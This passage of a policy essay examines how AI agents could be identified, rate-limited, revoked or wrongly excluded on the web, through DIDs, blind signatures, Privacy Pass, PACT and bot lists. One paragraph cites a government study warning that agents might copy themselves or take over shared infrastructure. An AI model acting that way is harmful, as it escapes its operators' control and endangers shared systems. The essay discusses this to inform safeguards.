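With a DID, the repairer can change hosts or issuers and keep the same record, so a threat from any one of them matters less. An agent identified by its hosting company's address, by contrast, loses its record when it moves to another host. A DID's lasting record also lets shops link the repairer's visits. The repairer could make a new DID for each shop, but would then need a separate credential for each DID or a credential that supports unlinkable proofs.

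### Revocation without a central provider

Cancelling a credential is harder when nobody runs the whole system. An issuer can publish a list of ones and zeros in which each credential has a position, and cancel a credential by changing its zero to a one. A shop downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the shop is checking. But a shop that keeps a copy for a day may accept a stolen credential for up to a day after the issuer cancels it.

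An agent may also carry credentials from three issuers, each with its own revocation list. If one list is offline, the shop must risk either turning away an honest customer or accepting a revoked credential. Credentials that expire within hours reduce the need for these lists, but the issuer can then exclude an agent by refusing to renew its credential, as with short-lived web certificates.

An issuer also cannot revoke the DID itself. If the trade association cancels the credential it issued, the repairer's agent keeps its DID and can use credentials from other issuers. A fraudster's agent can likewise keep its DID and use other issuers' credentials after one is cancelled.

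### Harmful agents that nobody can remove

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that organisations have the least control when agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. It considers failures such as agents copying themselves or taking over shared infrastructure. It also lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

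A scam agent's ERC-8004 record is permanent. The specification presents this as a benefit for auditors, who can trust that nobody has erased the evidence. Deleting the record wouldn't stop the agent, since it runs on somebody's computer, and its operator could register it again for a few cents. Chan and colleagues' shutdown plan relied on reporting an agent's ID to the company that ran it, but an agent with a self-made identifier may have no such company.

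Permanent records can also harm honest people. A false rating of the repairer's agent would stay on record forever, even if the reviewer withdrew it, whereas most negative entries in an American credit file are eventually removed.

A harmful agent still depends on businesses that can act against it. Its hosting company can switch it off, unless it runs on the operator's own machine. Agents' stablecoin payments are mostly in USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze any USDC the agent holds. Each shop can refuse to deal with the agent, but a fast-moving fraudulent agent may reach hundreds of shops before they all notice. A shared warning list would let shops act together, but whoever kept it would hold much of the power that DIDs were meant to take away.

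## Anonymous credentials that prove standing without naming the agent

To stop any one customer's agent from flooding it with requests, a shop only needs to know whether the agent is within a limit, not whose agent it is. An anonymous credential can prove that the agent is within the limit without giving the shop a name, web address or DID that would let it link one visit to the next. Cryptographers proposed the idea in the 1980s, and in June 2026 the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox committed to developing a version for the whole web.

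### Signing a message without seeing it

Many of these schemes use a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it can't read. Tiny numbers are enough to show how this works in RSA, a common signature system. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n = 33, so 40 becomes 7. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power d = 7, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e = 3, which is public and reverses the signing. Suppose the repairer's agent wants a signature on the message 5:

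1. The agent picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies the message by 8, which gives 40, or 7 after taking the remainder. It sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends back the 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14.
4. The agent later shows a shop the 5 and the 14. The shop calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

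Step 3 works because signing reverses cubing. The issuer turned the hidden 8 back into a 2, which the agent could then divide out.

The issuer has signed a message it never saw. If the shop later shows the issuer the 5 and the 14, the issuer still can't tell which customer they came from, because another customer who had sent a 10 could also have been hiding a 5, with a blinding factor of 29. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, points out that this secrecy doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. A future quantum computer could forge signatures, but it couldn't link old ones to the people who obtained them. Anyone can work out the secret 7 from 33 and 3, so real keys are over 600 digits long.

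### Privacy Pass and the difficulty of revocation

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, turns such signatures into single-use tokens. According to Mozilla, it began in 2018 to spare users of the anonymity network Tor Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out. The user's software generates a long random string, gets a blind signature on it and gives both to a website. The site checks the signature and makes sure it hasn't seen the string before.

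Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how such credentials could work for agents. An AI company would let each logged-in user collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. If one user attacked a shop, the shop could limit the damage without blocking everyone else on the same platform. The AI company would know who its users are but not where they used their tokens, and the shop would know only that somebody had passed the company's check.

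The same secrecy makes tokens hard to revoke. Suppose an agent collects 100 tokens and uses two of them to attack the shop. The shop can refuse those two requests, but neither it nor the issuer can tell which other tokens belong to the attacker. The issuer could cancel every token signed with the same key, but honest people would lose theirs too.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies ARC, which replaces the batch of tokens with one credential that works N times. For each visit, the agent computes a number from a secret in the credential, the site's name and a counter that can take only N values. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules, which reveals neither the secret nor the counter. If N = 3, the first three numbers look unrelated. On a fourth visit, the agent has to reuse a counter value, which produces a number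 the site has already seen, so the site turns the agent away.

The IETF's working group gave up on Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) on 22 July 2026. According to the record for Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep visits unlinkable against quantum computers. Without that protection, somebody could store records of visits now and link them once such computers exist, which Patton thinks could be as early as 2029.

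Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site cut off an attacker without anyone having to identify it. The credential contains a hidden balance. The agent spends part of it on each visit, and the site returns a fresh credential with the rest. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains that the site can decline to return one if the agent misbehaves. The drawback is that the agent must wait for each new credential before making another request, so it can't use one credential to open ten product pages at once.

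ARC and ACT could concentrate power because, in their basic versions, whoever checks a credential needs the issuer's private key. Only sites on Cloudflare's network could therefore accept a credential that Cloudflare issued. Versions that anyone can check are possible but take more computation, so the more efficient design favours companies that already filter traffic for millions of sites.

### PACT and the search for something scarce

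On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Mozilla's version of the design is based on the observation that bots do damage through volume. A site can therefore protect itself with a rate limit, provided an attacker can't get a new allowance by inventing a new identity. Preventing this requires tying each allowance to something scarce. Apple's Private Access Tokens use the device as the scarce resource and verify it through attestation, so access depends on hardware and software that the manufacturer approves.

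Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that paid subscriptions, phone numbers and accounts in good standing are scarce. It gives the example of a VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses. Many sites block all VPN users because abusers and honest customers share the same addresses. If the VPN company vouched for each paying subscriber, a site could limit subscribers individually.

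For the repairer, the roles might look like this:

| Role in PACT | Who might hold it | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, which issues Endorsements | The repairer's phone company | Who collected Endorsements, but not where they spend them |
| Moderator, which exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential | The parts shop, or a company that handles rate limits for many shops | That one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for somebody |
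| Site | The parts shop | Whether the visitor has a valid Credential and is within the limit |

The Moderator doesn't learn which Anchor vouched for the visitor. This protects the visitor's privacy, because a list of the places where someone has an account could identify them, and a single entry might reveal that they belong to a political party or use a particular clinic. It also means that a shop that accepts both Google and a small Anchor can't treat the small Anchor's customers worse.

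But this gives a shop a reason to reject the small Anchor. Suppose the shop would let Google's account holders start with 100 requests, but members of a repairers' association with only 10. If it accepts both, it has to start everyone at 10 because it can't tell them apart. Visitors can earn a larger allowance by behaving well, but the shop could instead accept only Google and start everyone at 100.

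Sites also can't easily see which Anchor's customers cause trouble, so a new Anchor has no simple way to earn a good reputation. Mozilla wants to solve this with encrypted reports that sites could add up without reading individual reports. It warns that sites without good information would choose Anchors cautiously, which could create new gatekeepers. PACT's openness therefore depends heavily on this unfinished part of the design.

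An AI agent could use its user's Credentials, and a site would not need to give it more access than the user has. Alternatively, the company that runs an agent could become an Anchor and vouch for it. Shops would have little reason to recognise the repairer as an Anchor, but the repairer's agent could rely on the repairer's own standing, and nobody would have to approve its code. If someone hijacked the agent and the Moderator cut off its Credential, the repairer could use another Endorsement to start again.

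PACT wasn't yet in use at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). That month Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, proposed protocols for the design in *MoLE Protocols* (2026) under a new name, Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements. The IETF has opened a mailing list for the project, but the list doesn't make it an official work item.

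### Whether an optional token stays optional

*The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026), a critique published the day after the announcement, accepts most of the cryptography but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. It also predicts a "ratchet effect", in which tokens that at first only let their holders skip a CAPTCHA become compulsory as more visitors have them. This is similar to what happens in the earlier model when c rises. The critique expects archives, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers to lose out.

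Mozilla answers that visitors without an Endorsement would be no worse off than today, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another service. But Mozilla also writes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so a site with a better test would have good reason to drop the CAPTCHA. Logging in would then be the main alternative for visitors without an Endorsement, and they would have to give up the privacy that PACT is meant to protect.

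Fraudsters could also collect tokens in bulk and sell them. If a phone number cost $2 and yielded 20 Endorsements (invented figures), each would cost 10 cents, and fraudsters could sell them at a profit to anyone who could make more than 10 cents from one. An Anchor could issue fewer Endorsements per customer, but it would have to reliably recognise returning customers. According to the critique, designers will probably use the device's security chip for this, which would bring back the dependence on manufacturers that Mozilla wants to avoid.

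The critique calls for many independent issuers, an appeals process for people they refuse, and a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without tokens. EU law similarly bars services from restricting or disadvantaging people who choose not to use the digital identity wallets that member states must offer by the end of 2026. No such rule covers PACT, and one would be hard to enforce against a site that claimed to be slowing visitors down for some other reason.

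### Bots that prove membership of a group

A price-comparison bot may have no personal account to rely on. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that the bot's operator register with an "attester", which might check that the operator is a real company or charge it $100. The bot can then prove to any site that this attester has approved it, without revealing which bot it is. The site gives the bot a rate-limited credential, and a number tied to the site and the current period stops the bot from collecting another too soon.

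Anonymous credentials would help with the Consumer Reports problem that came up in the Web Bot Auth working group. A shop couldn't use the credential to pick out Consumer Reports' bot and show it special prices. To exclude the bot using the credential, the shop would have to reject everyone the attester had approved, including bots that bring it customers. The protection depends on how many members the attester has, since a shop could easily guess who was visiting if there were only three. The bot's internet address might also identify it.

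Sites would give up useful tools in return. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the system can't support lists of individual bots to admit or block, or audits of a particular bot's behaviour. If one bot in a group of 1,000 copies a site's articles while staying within its rate limit, the site can complain to the attester but can't identify the bot, so it may reject the other 999 as well.

The proposal also does little to prevent concentration among attesters. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to be able to visit most sites with only a few credentials. They note that this is easiest with few attesters, though many could work if sites agreed on a small number of policies. They also consider a large network acting as the attester for the sites it hosts. Such a network could refuse a bot across all those sites, but it couldn't quietly exclude the bot from one customer's site unless it set up a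 separate issuer for that customer.

The April version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) relied on ARC, which the IETF has since dropped, although Rescorla and Barnes had said other methods could work. The July revision borrows its terms from Schlesinger and colleagues' project and calls the attester an Anchor.

### One credential per person

PACT's designers want to know that a visitor has something scarce. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose using the fact of being a particular human. An issuer would give each eligible person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a tax number or meeting them in person. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which one.

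The credential produces a different lasting pseudonym for each service. A forum can therefore ban someone and keep them from returning under a new name, which it couldn't do with Privacy Pass tokens. But the ban applies only to that forum, because services can't match a user's pseudonyms, even if they and the issuer share all their records. If a shop wrongly banned the repairer, the repairer could still use every other shop.

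Adler and colleagues say that checks on the power of issuers and services are one of four areas that need careful management. In their summary, they recommend several trusted issuers, so that people can choose between, for example, one that relies on government documents and one that relies on biometrics. Having several issuers would help someone whom one issuer refuses, but it weakens the limit of one credential per person. A forum that accepts ten issuers may get ten accounts from the same spammer. Services that care most about fake accounts will therefore want fewer issuers than people who fear exclusion will.

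World, the best-known attempt to build such a system, is older than the paper. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it, and it launched as Worldcoin in 2023. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled, and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency for a scan. Both objections concerned how World enrolled people, so better secrecy after enrollment couldn't fix them. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, don't endorse any particular system and stress that a personhood credential needn't involve biometrics.

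### Cloudflare's test for an open web

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the underlying problem as having to choose two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. On today's web, anyone can visit a site without giving a name, but a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Logging in through an existing account makes people accountable but also identifies them. Cloudflare considers decentralisation essential and admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build a system with all three properties.

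Cloudflare proposes that any new method should let anyone, anywhere, build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If attestation by particular manufacturers became the only signal that worked, Cloudflare writes, "we should stop". This is a demanding test for a company in its position, but no outside body can hold Cloudflare to it. Cloudflare also warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token that now shows its holder solved a puzzle could later show that they have an Apple or Google account.

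Apple's Private Access Tokens would fail the test if sites required them. PACT could pass, since a repairer who built a laptop from spare parts could still get an Endorsement from their phone company. But the test covers devices and software, and barely addresses people whom issuers refuse. A recent migrant with an ordinary phone but no bank account, phone contract or long-standing email address might find no Anchor willing to vouch for them.

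Anonymous credentials give the most protection to people who already have one. In the earlier example of an opposition party, an official could stop the party's agents everywhere by adding one entry to a shared revocation list. With unlinkable credentials, neither the official nor the shops could tell from the credentials which agents belonged to the party. The official could still order issuers to refuse to renew party members' credentials, and shorter lifetimes would make this work faster, as with web certificates.

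The official could also press shops to accept only issuers that follow the government's orders. The mathematics would still stop those issuers from tracking the people they admitted, but it wouldn't help anyone they turned away.

Even the repairer's privacy would be incomplete. Cloudflare notes that a site can still link visits through internet addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. The agent could compare pump prices at twenty shops without showing any of them a lasting identifier, but to order two pumps it would have to give one shop a delivery address and payment details.

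## Which design choices made exclusion harder

A phone company might help the repairer get an anonymous credential, but the parts shop could still refuse to accept credentials issued by that company. All nine cases have a similar gap. The government registers and PACT, the main plan for anonymous credentials, weren't operating in late 2026, so their rows describe hypothetical losses.

| Case | Strongest control point | What the excluded lost | Alternatives | Appeal | What limited abuse |
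|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older registration schemes | The state, or a guild it had chartered | The right to print, incorporate, move or collect rations | Partnerships for businesses, almost nothing for food | The guild's own court in England, independent courts in India | Expiry dates, open incorporation, court rulings |
| Web certificates | Browser makers | An authority's business, a website's visitors | Another authority, unless sanctions bind them all | No independent review beforehand | Public logs, automatic issuance |
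| App stores | Apple and Google | Customers on that kind of phone | Websites, other stores, Android's override | Courts and EU regulators | The Digital Markets Act |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare, through its list | Easier passage through many sites' filters | Sites that use other filters or lists | Resubmission to Cloudflare | Site owners' final say |
| Payment networks | Visa and Mastercard | Card payments | Bank transfers, stablecoins | Courts, for those with a contract | Rival networks, the wish to earn fees |
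| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Amazon | Use of an agent at Amazon | Other shops, shopping by hand | Courts | A narrow reading of anti-hacking law |
| Government registers | The FTC, the Estonian state | An agent's access to large platforms or public services | Doing the task by hand | Detailed against platforms, thin against the FTC | General administrative law |
| Decentralised identifiers | Issuers that shops trust | Useful credentials, but not the identifier | Other issuers | Up to each issuer | Freedom to change issuers |
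| Anonymous credentials | Issuers, and the sites that choose among them | Quick and private access | CAPTCHAs, logging in | Nothing settled | Sites' inability to single out one holder |

In most of these cases, whoever decided which credentials or agents counted had more power than anyone else, including the people who signed credentials. The cases differ in too many ways to measure how much any one safeguard achieved. Only India's ration reform included a randomised trial, which measured the harm caused by a requirement rather than the effect of a safeguard. The other cases show how a safeguard worked or failed in one setting.

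### Fixed tests and a choice of issuers

Let's Encrypt and Britain's company registrar decide applications by fixed tests, so applicants know in advance what they must do to be accepted and don't have to please anyone. Cloudflare has partly adopted this approach. Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators* that bot submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, too many for staff to judge one by one. Software now checks whether a bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its name could be confused with another bot's, and whether its proof of identity works. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away, and staff review the doubtful cases.

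A test that is easy for a repairer to pass is also easy for a fraudster to pass. Whoever writes the test can use it to exclude people, as New York did by requiring $100,000 to start a bank and Cloudflare did by requiring 1,000 requests a day.

Having several issuers protects people against one issuer's mistakes, provided the issuers make different ones. For example, if two issuers each wrongly refuse 2% of honest applicants (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, only 0.04% of applicants are refused by both. If the issuers rely on the same faulty database, both refuse the same 2%. Russian websites faced a similar lack of independence when they moved from GlobalSign to authorities that then revoked their certificates too.

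More issuers also give attackers more targets. If ten issuers each have an independent 1% risk of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year is almost 10%. When attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, they could create fake certificates for sites such as Google because browsers let every issuer vouch for any site. Limiting each issuer to one country or trade would contain the damage from a break-in.

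A choice of issuers is worth little unless shops have to accept the smaller ones. The EU's compromise over Article 45 could be a model for this duty. Browser makers must recognise approved issuers but can take precautions against one with a documented security problem. A shop could still present a commercial preference as a security concern, so someone outside the shop has to review its reasons.

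AI agents also lack credential issuers. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to bring the parties together, but note that none has done so. An issuer that depends on one government's funding would find it hard to refuse that government, which is a reason to copy Let's Encrypt's reliance on many small funders as well as its software.

### Why an open protocol isn't enough

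With an open protocol, anyone can issue credentials or publish a list, but nobody has to accept them. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from something the internet does. Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid this but aren't sufficient, because the causes are often economic or legal. The RFC appears in the same series as the IETF's standards, but it gives Nottingham's own view.

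XMPP is a chat protocol that lets people on different services write to each other. Many of the largest operators adopted it but kept their users from reaching other services, which they could do because connecting to others was voluntary. A large network could likewise adopt Cloudflare's open list format and load only its own list.

Spreading one function across many parties can also shift control to another function. Thousands of computers run Ethereum, but its switch away from energy-intensive mining still needed central coordination, which most people welcomed. Bodies set up to supervise a shared system, such as the CA/Browser Forum, can fall under the influence of the companies they supervise.

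Nottingham does see uses for central bodies, because the public has limited attention and can watch one institution more easily than fifty. Where a protocol brings in a third party, the document recommends that at least one of the two communicating parties should have actively chosen it, and that it should see and control only what it needs to. Cloudflare meets the first recommendation at the parts shop, because the shop hired it. The second is harder to meet, because Cloudflare relays the shop's traffic and can read the whole order, although it only needs to check the signature.

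The document also points out that lawmakers can make interoperability compulsory, which a standards body can't. For agents, that would mean an open list format and a law requiring large networks to load lists kept by others.

### Keeping identity separate from permission

China's household registration used one record both to identify people and to decide who got grain. Web Bot Auth separates identity from access, so an agent blocked by one shop keeps its key and its good record with other shops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise favours a lasting identity record combined with narrow permissions that expire quickly. It would require fresh approval whenever an agent gains a new tool, such as when an agent that could only read a calendar becomes able to make payments. This is sensible, but it also gives whoever grants approval more chances to refuse.

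*VERA* (2026) proposes cancelling a single delegation without affecting the rest of the agent's authority. Suppose one price-comparison agent works for the repairer and for a colleague. If either withdraws, the agent can carry on for the other. If both withdraw at once, it has to stop, so the software must work out the combined effect of simultaneous cancellations. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cancelling a lead agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it. This stops a hijacked group of agents faster but risks stopping more legitimate work.

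The same idea can protect people who share a hosted agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for the account. A site no longer has to block a million people to stop one, but it can also recognise that person when they return.

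These design choices fail if shops treat being on a list as permission to enter. Removing an agent from the list then also shuts it out of those shops, even if the designers didn't intend that.

### Logs, reasons and the right to appeal

Certificate logs don't show which applicants an authority refused. One remedy would be to require issuers to give every applicant a signed, dated receipt and to decide by a deadline. An applicant could then prove that an issuer had left an application undecided for three months.

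The draft AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office comes closest to a public log of refusals, because anyone could read the platforms' reports and security standards. Fraudsters could also read the standards and learn what to imitate. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, would attach a reason, a time and an authorised party to every change in a credential's status. It also distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. A wrongly suspended operator should want restoration, because a new credential might lack the old one's history.

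Giving reasons for an exclusion helps only if somebody can act on them in time. Epic got its Swedish account back in two days, after the European Commission started asking questions, while DataCell waited almost two years for a court decision. Cloudflare now gives reasons to applicants it rejects, but for bots already on its list it publishes grounds for removal and no appeal procedure. One ground is that an attacker has compromised the service's internet addresses. Removal makes sense during the attack, but the operator is also a victim and needs a way to get back on the list afterwards.

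### Credentials that move, and credentials that can't be linked

Phone companies lost a hold over their customers when people could keep their number after switching. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* mentions this precedent in connection with Warner's bill. A portable credential would let the repairer take two years of honest orders to a new host. But a fraudster may be able to buy a portable record, as with the agent numbers and ratings for sale under ERC-8004. Tying the record to one operator would prevent sales but reduce privacy somewhat. A dominant host could also undo portability by adding its own features that no other host can read. Even with a portable credential, the operator still needs a host that will take the agent.

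Unlinkable proofs prevent a shop or whoever keeps a list from singling out one agent to punish. They hide real offenders just as well, and they don't help anyone the issuers refuse to give a credential.

### Limits on the requirement and on the list's keeper

Requiring identification only when the stakes are high reduces what a credential issuer or registry operator can take away. India's Supreme Court ended mandatory Aadhaar for bank accounts and phones but not for food rations, where a wrong refusal hurts most. "High stakes" therefore has to refer to the damage an agent could do, not to how badly a person needs the service.

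If a shop asks for a credential only above $200, a thief can avoid the check by splitting $5,000 into 26 orders. A limit on the daily total would stop this, but the shop would have to recognise that the orders come from the same buyer. A rate-limited anonymous credential could help without identifying the buyer. Nothing stops a cautious shop from lowering its threshold every year until every purchase requires a credential.

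Barring a list's operator from competing with those it lists removes one motive for abuse. American regulators did something similar when they took away AT&T's power to approve telephones. But Cloudflare knows how to judge bots because it sells services that handle them, and an operator without such a business would need another source of money and expertise. The ban also wouldn't prevent exclusions that governments demand. SWIFT didn't compete with the Iranian banks it disconnected, and Apple had no app that competed with ICEBlock when it removed it.

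### Fast revocation

Most of these safeguards slow the removal of an agent, which is a problem when the agent is emptying someone's bank account. The certificate authority DigiCert faced this conflict in July 2024. According to the public incident report *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company had left an underscore out of one of its tests of who controls a web address. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates.

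DigiCert warned its customers, but many missed the message and some took it for a scam. About 20 hours after the warning, Alegeus, a health industry company, got a temporary court order protecting its own certificates. Other customers said that critical infrastructure was at risk. DigiCert extended the deadline to five days and tried to work out who needed the extra time, but gave up when the requests overwhelmed its staff. The extension ended up covering almost everyone who hadn't yet replaced their certificates.

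One commenter on the report concluded that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling customers, so that nobody could have sued in time. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) describes such court orders as "an existential threat", because customers could use them in large numbers to get around security rules. An authority that delays revocation may also lose its place on the browsers' lists, and with it all its customers. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that many of the failures for which Chrome had just dropped Entrust were late revocations.

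The rule's main fault was that it did too little to distinguish a missing underscore from an attack in progress. Five days was bearable for a paperwork defect but would be far too long for an agent that was stealing money. Google's Chrome team agreed that customers faced real difficulties but said it had no authority to grant exceptions.

People should always be able to cancel their own agent's authority quickly, and this doesn't conflict with making exclusion harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that under common law, a principal can remain bound by an agent's deals after revoking its authority if the other party acts in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. If a thief hijacks a repairer's agent, the repairer will want every shop to know within seconds that the agent's authority has been cancelled.

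When somebody else wants to stop the agent, a simple rule shows what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the agent is harmful, D the damage it would do in an hour, and L what an honest operator would lose in an hour of suspension. Suspending the agent is worthwhile if

pD > (1 − p)L

With D = 1,000 and L = 20 (invented figures), the agent should stop once p passes 2%. This evidence is so weak that about 98 of every 100 agents suspended at that threshold would be honest. An instant suspension is therefore justified, but there is a strong case for investigating before making it permanent.

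**Temporary suspension with later review** can make it harder to exclude an agent permanently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives agents four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that stopping an agent doesn't erase its record. The suspension should end after perhaps a day unless a reviewer extends it. An attacker may wait for it to end, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent can remain a dormant threat if its registration and trust relationships survive. An official could also suspend the same agent every morning, unless each suspension required new evidence. Even a one-day suspension could harm an opposition party if a government suspended its agents on election day.

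**Multi-party approval** would make exclusion harder. Suppose a permanent revocation needs the agreement of three out of five institutions, and each would wrongly agree 10% of the time. If they judge independently, a wrongful revocation would be approved about 0.9% of the time. The internet's root servers already have this kind of protection, because independent organisations run them. But institutions under the same pressure don't judge independently. Visa and Mastercard, for example, both cut off payments to WikiLeaks. Collecting three approvals at night is also slow, so this method suits permanent revocations better than emergency ones.

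**Limits on single actions** reduce the need for either. If a spending cap and a delay on large transfers cut D from 1,000 to 100, the threshold for suspension rises from 2% to about 17%, and far fewer honest agents are suspended. A shop can set these limits without consulting a registry. They work poorly against large groups. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a finding that about 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a limit of ten actions each would still have allowed 7,000. Limits also can't undo the theft of a medical record, which takes only one action.

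The best arrangement is probably to limit ordinary actions by default, let one institution suspend an agent for a day, and require several institutions to agree to any longer suspension. None of the nine cases included this combination, so its weaknesses in practice are unknown.

### The repairer after a wrongful delisting

Suppose the keeper of the list the parts shop uses mistakes the repairer's agent for a scraper on Monday morning and decides to remove it. Three of the design choices could still let the agent order the two pumps that day. The keeper might have to give notice and leave the agent on the list during an appeal. The agent might already be on a second list that the shop must accept. Or the shop might not ask for identification for a $180 order.

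The exemption for small orders is the most useful of these, because it works even if every list contains the same mistake. But a bot filter usually acts when an agent opens the first page, before anyone knows what the agent will buy. The exemption therefore has to cover reading product pages at a moderate speed, or the agent will never reach the checkout.

Other choices would help later in the week. An automatic fixed test could put the agent back on the list within hours, if the keeper allows a new application. A portable record would make it easier to join another list. Because the agent's identity is separate from its permission to enter this shop, shops that keep their own records could still serve it. A log and a written reason would help the repairer win an appeal but wouldn't get the pumps delivered. An unlinkable credential would have kept the list's keeper from singling out the agent,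 though the repairer would then depend on whoever vouched for them. Barring the keeper from competing with the repairer would make no difference, since the removal was an honest mistake.

If a government had ordered the delisting, it could order the second list's operator to do the same and override the notice period. The exemption for small orders would be harder to take away from one person, because the shop doesn't check whose agent is buying. The government would have to end the exemption for everyone or use the person's delivery address to block the pump order.
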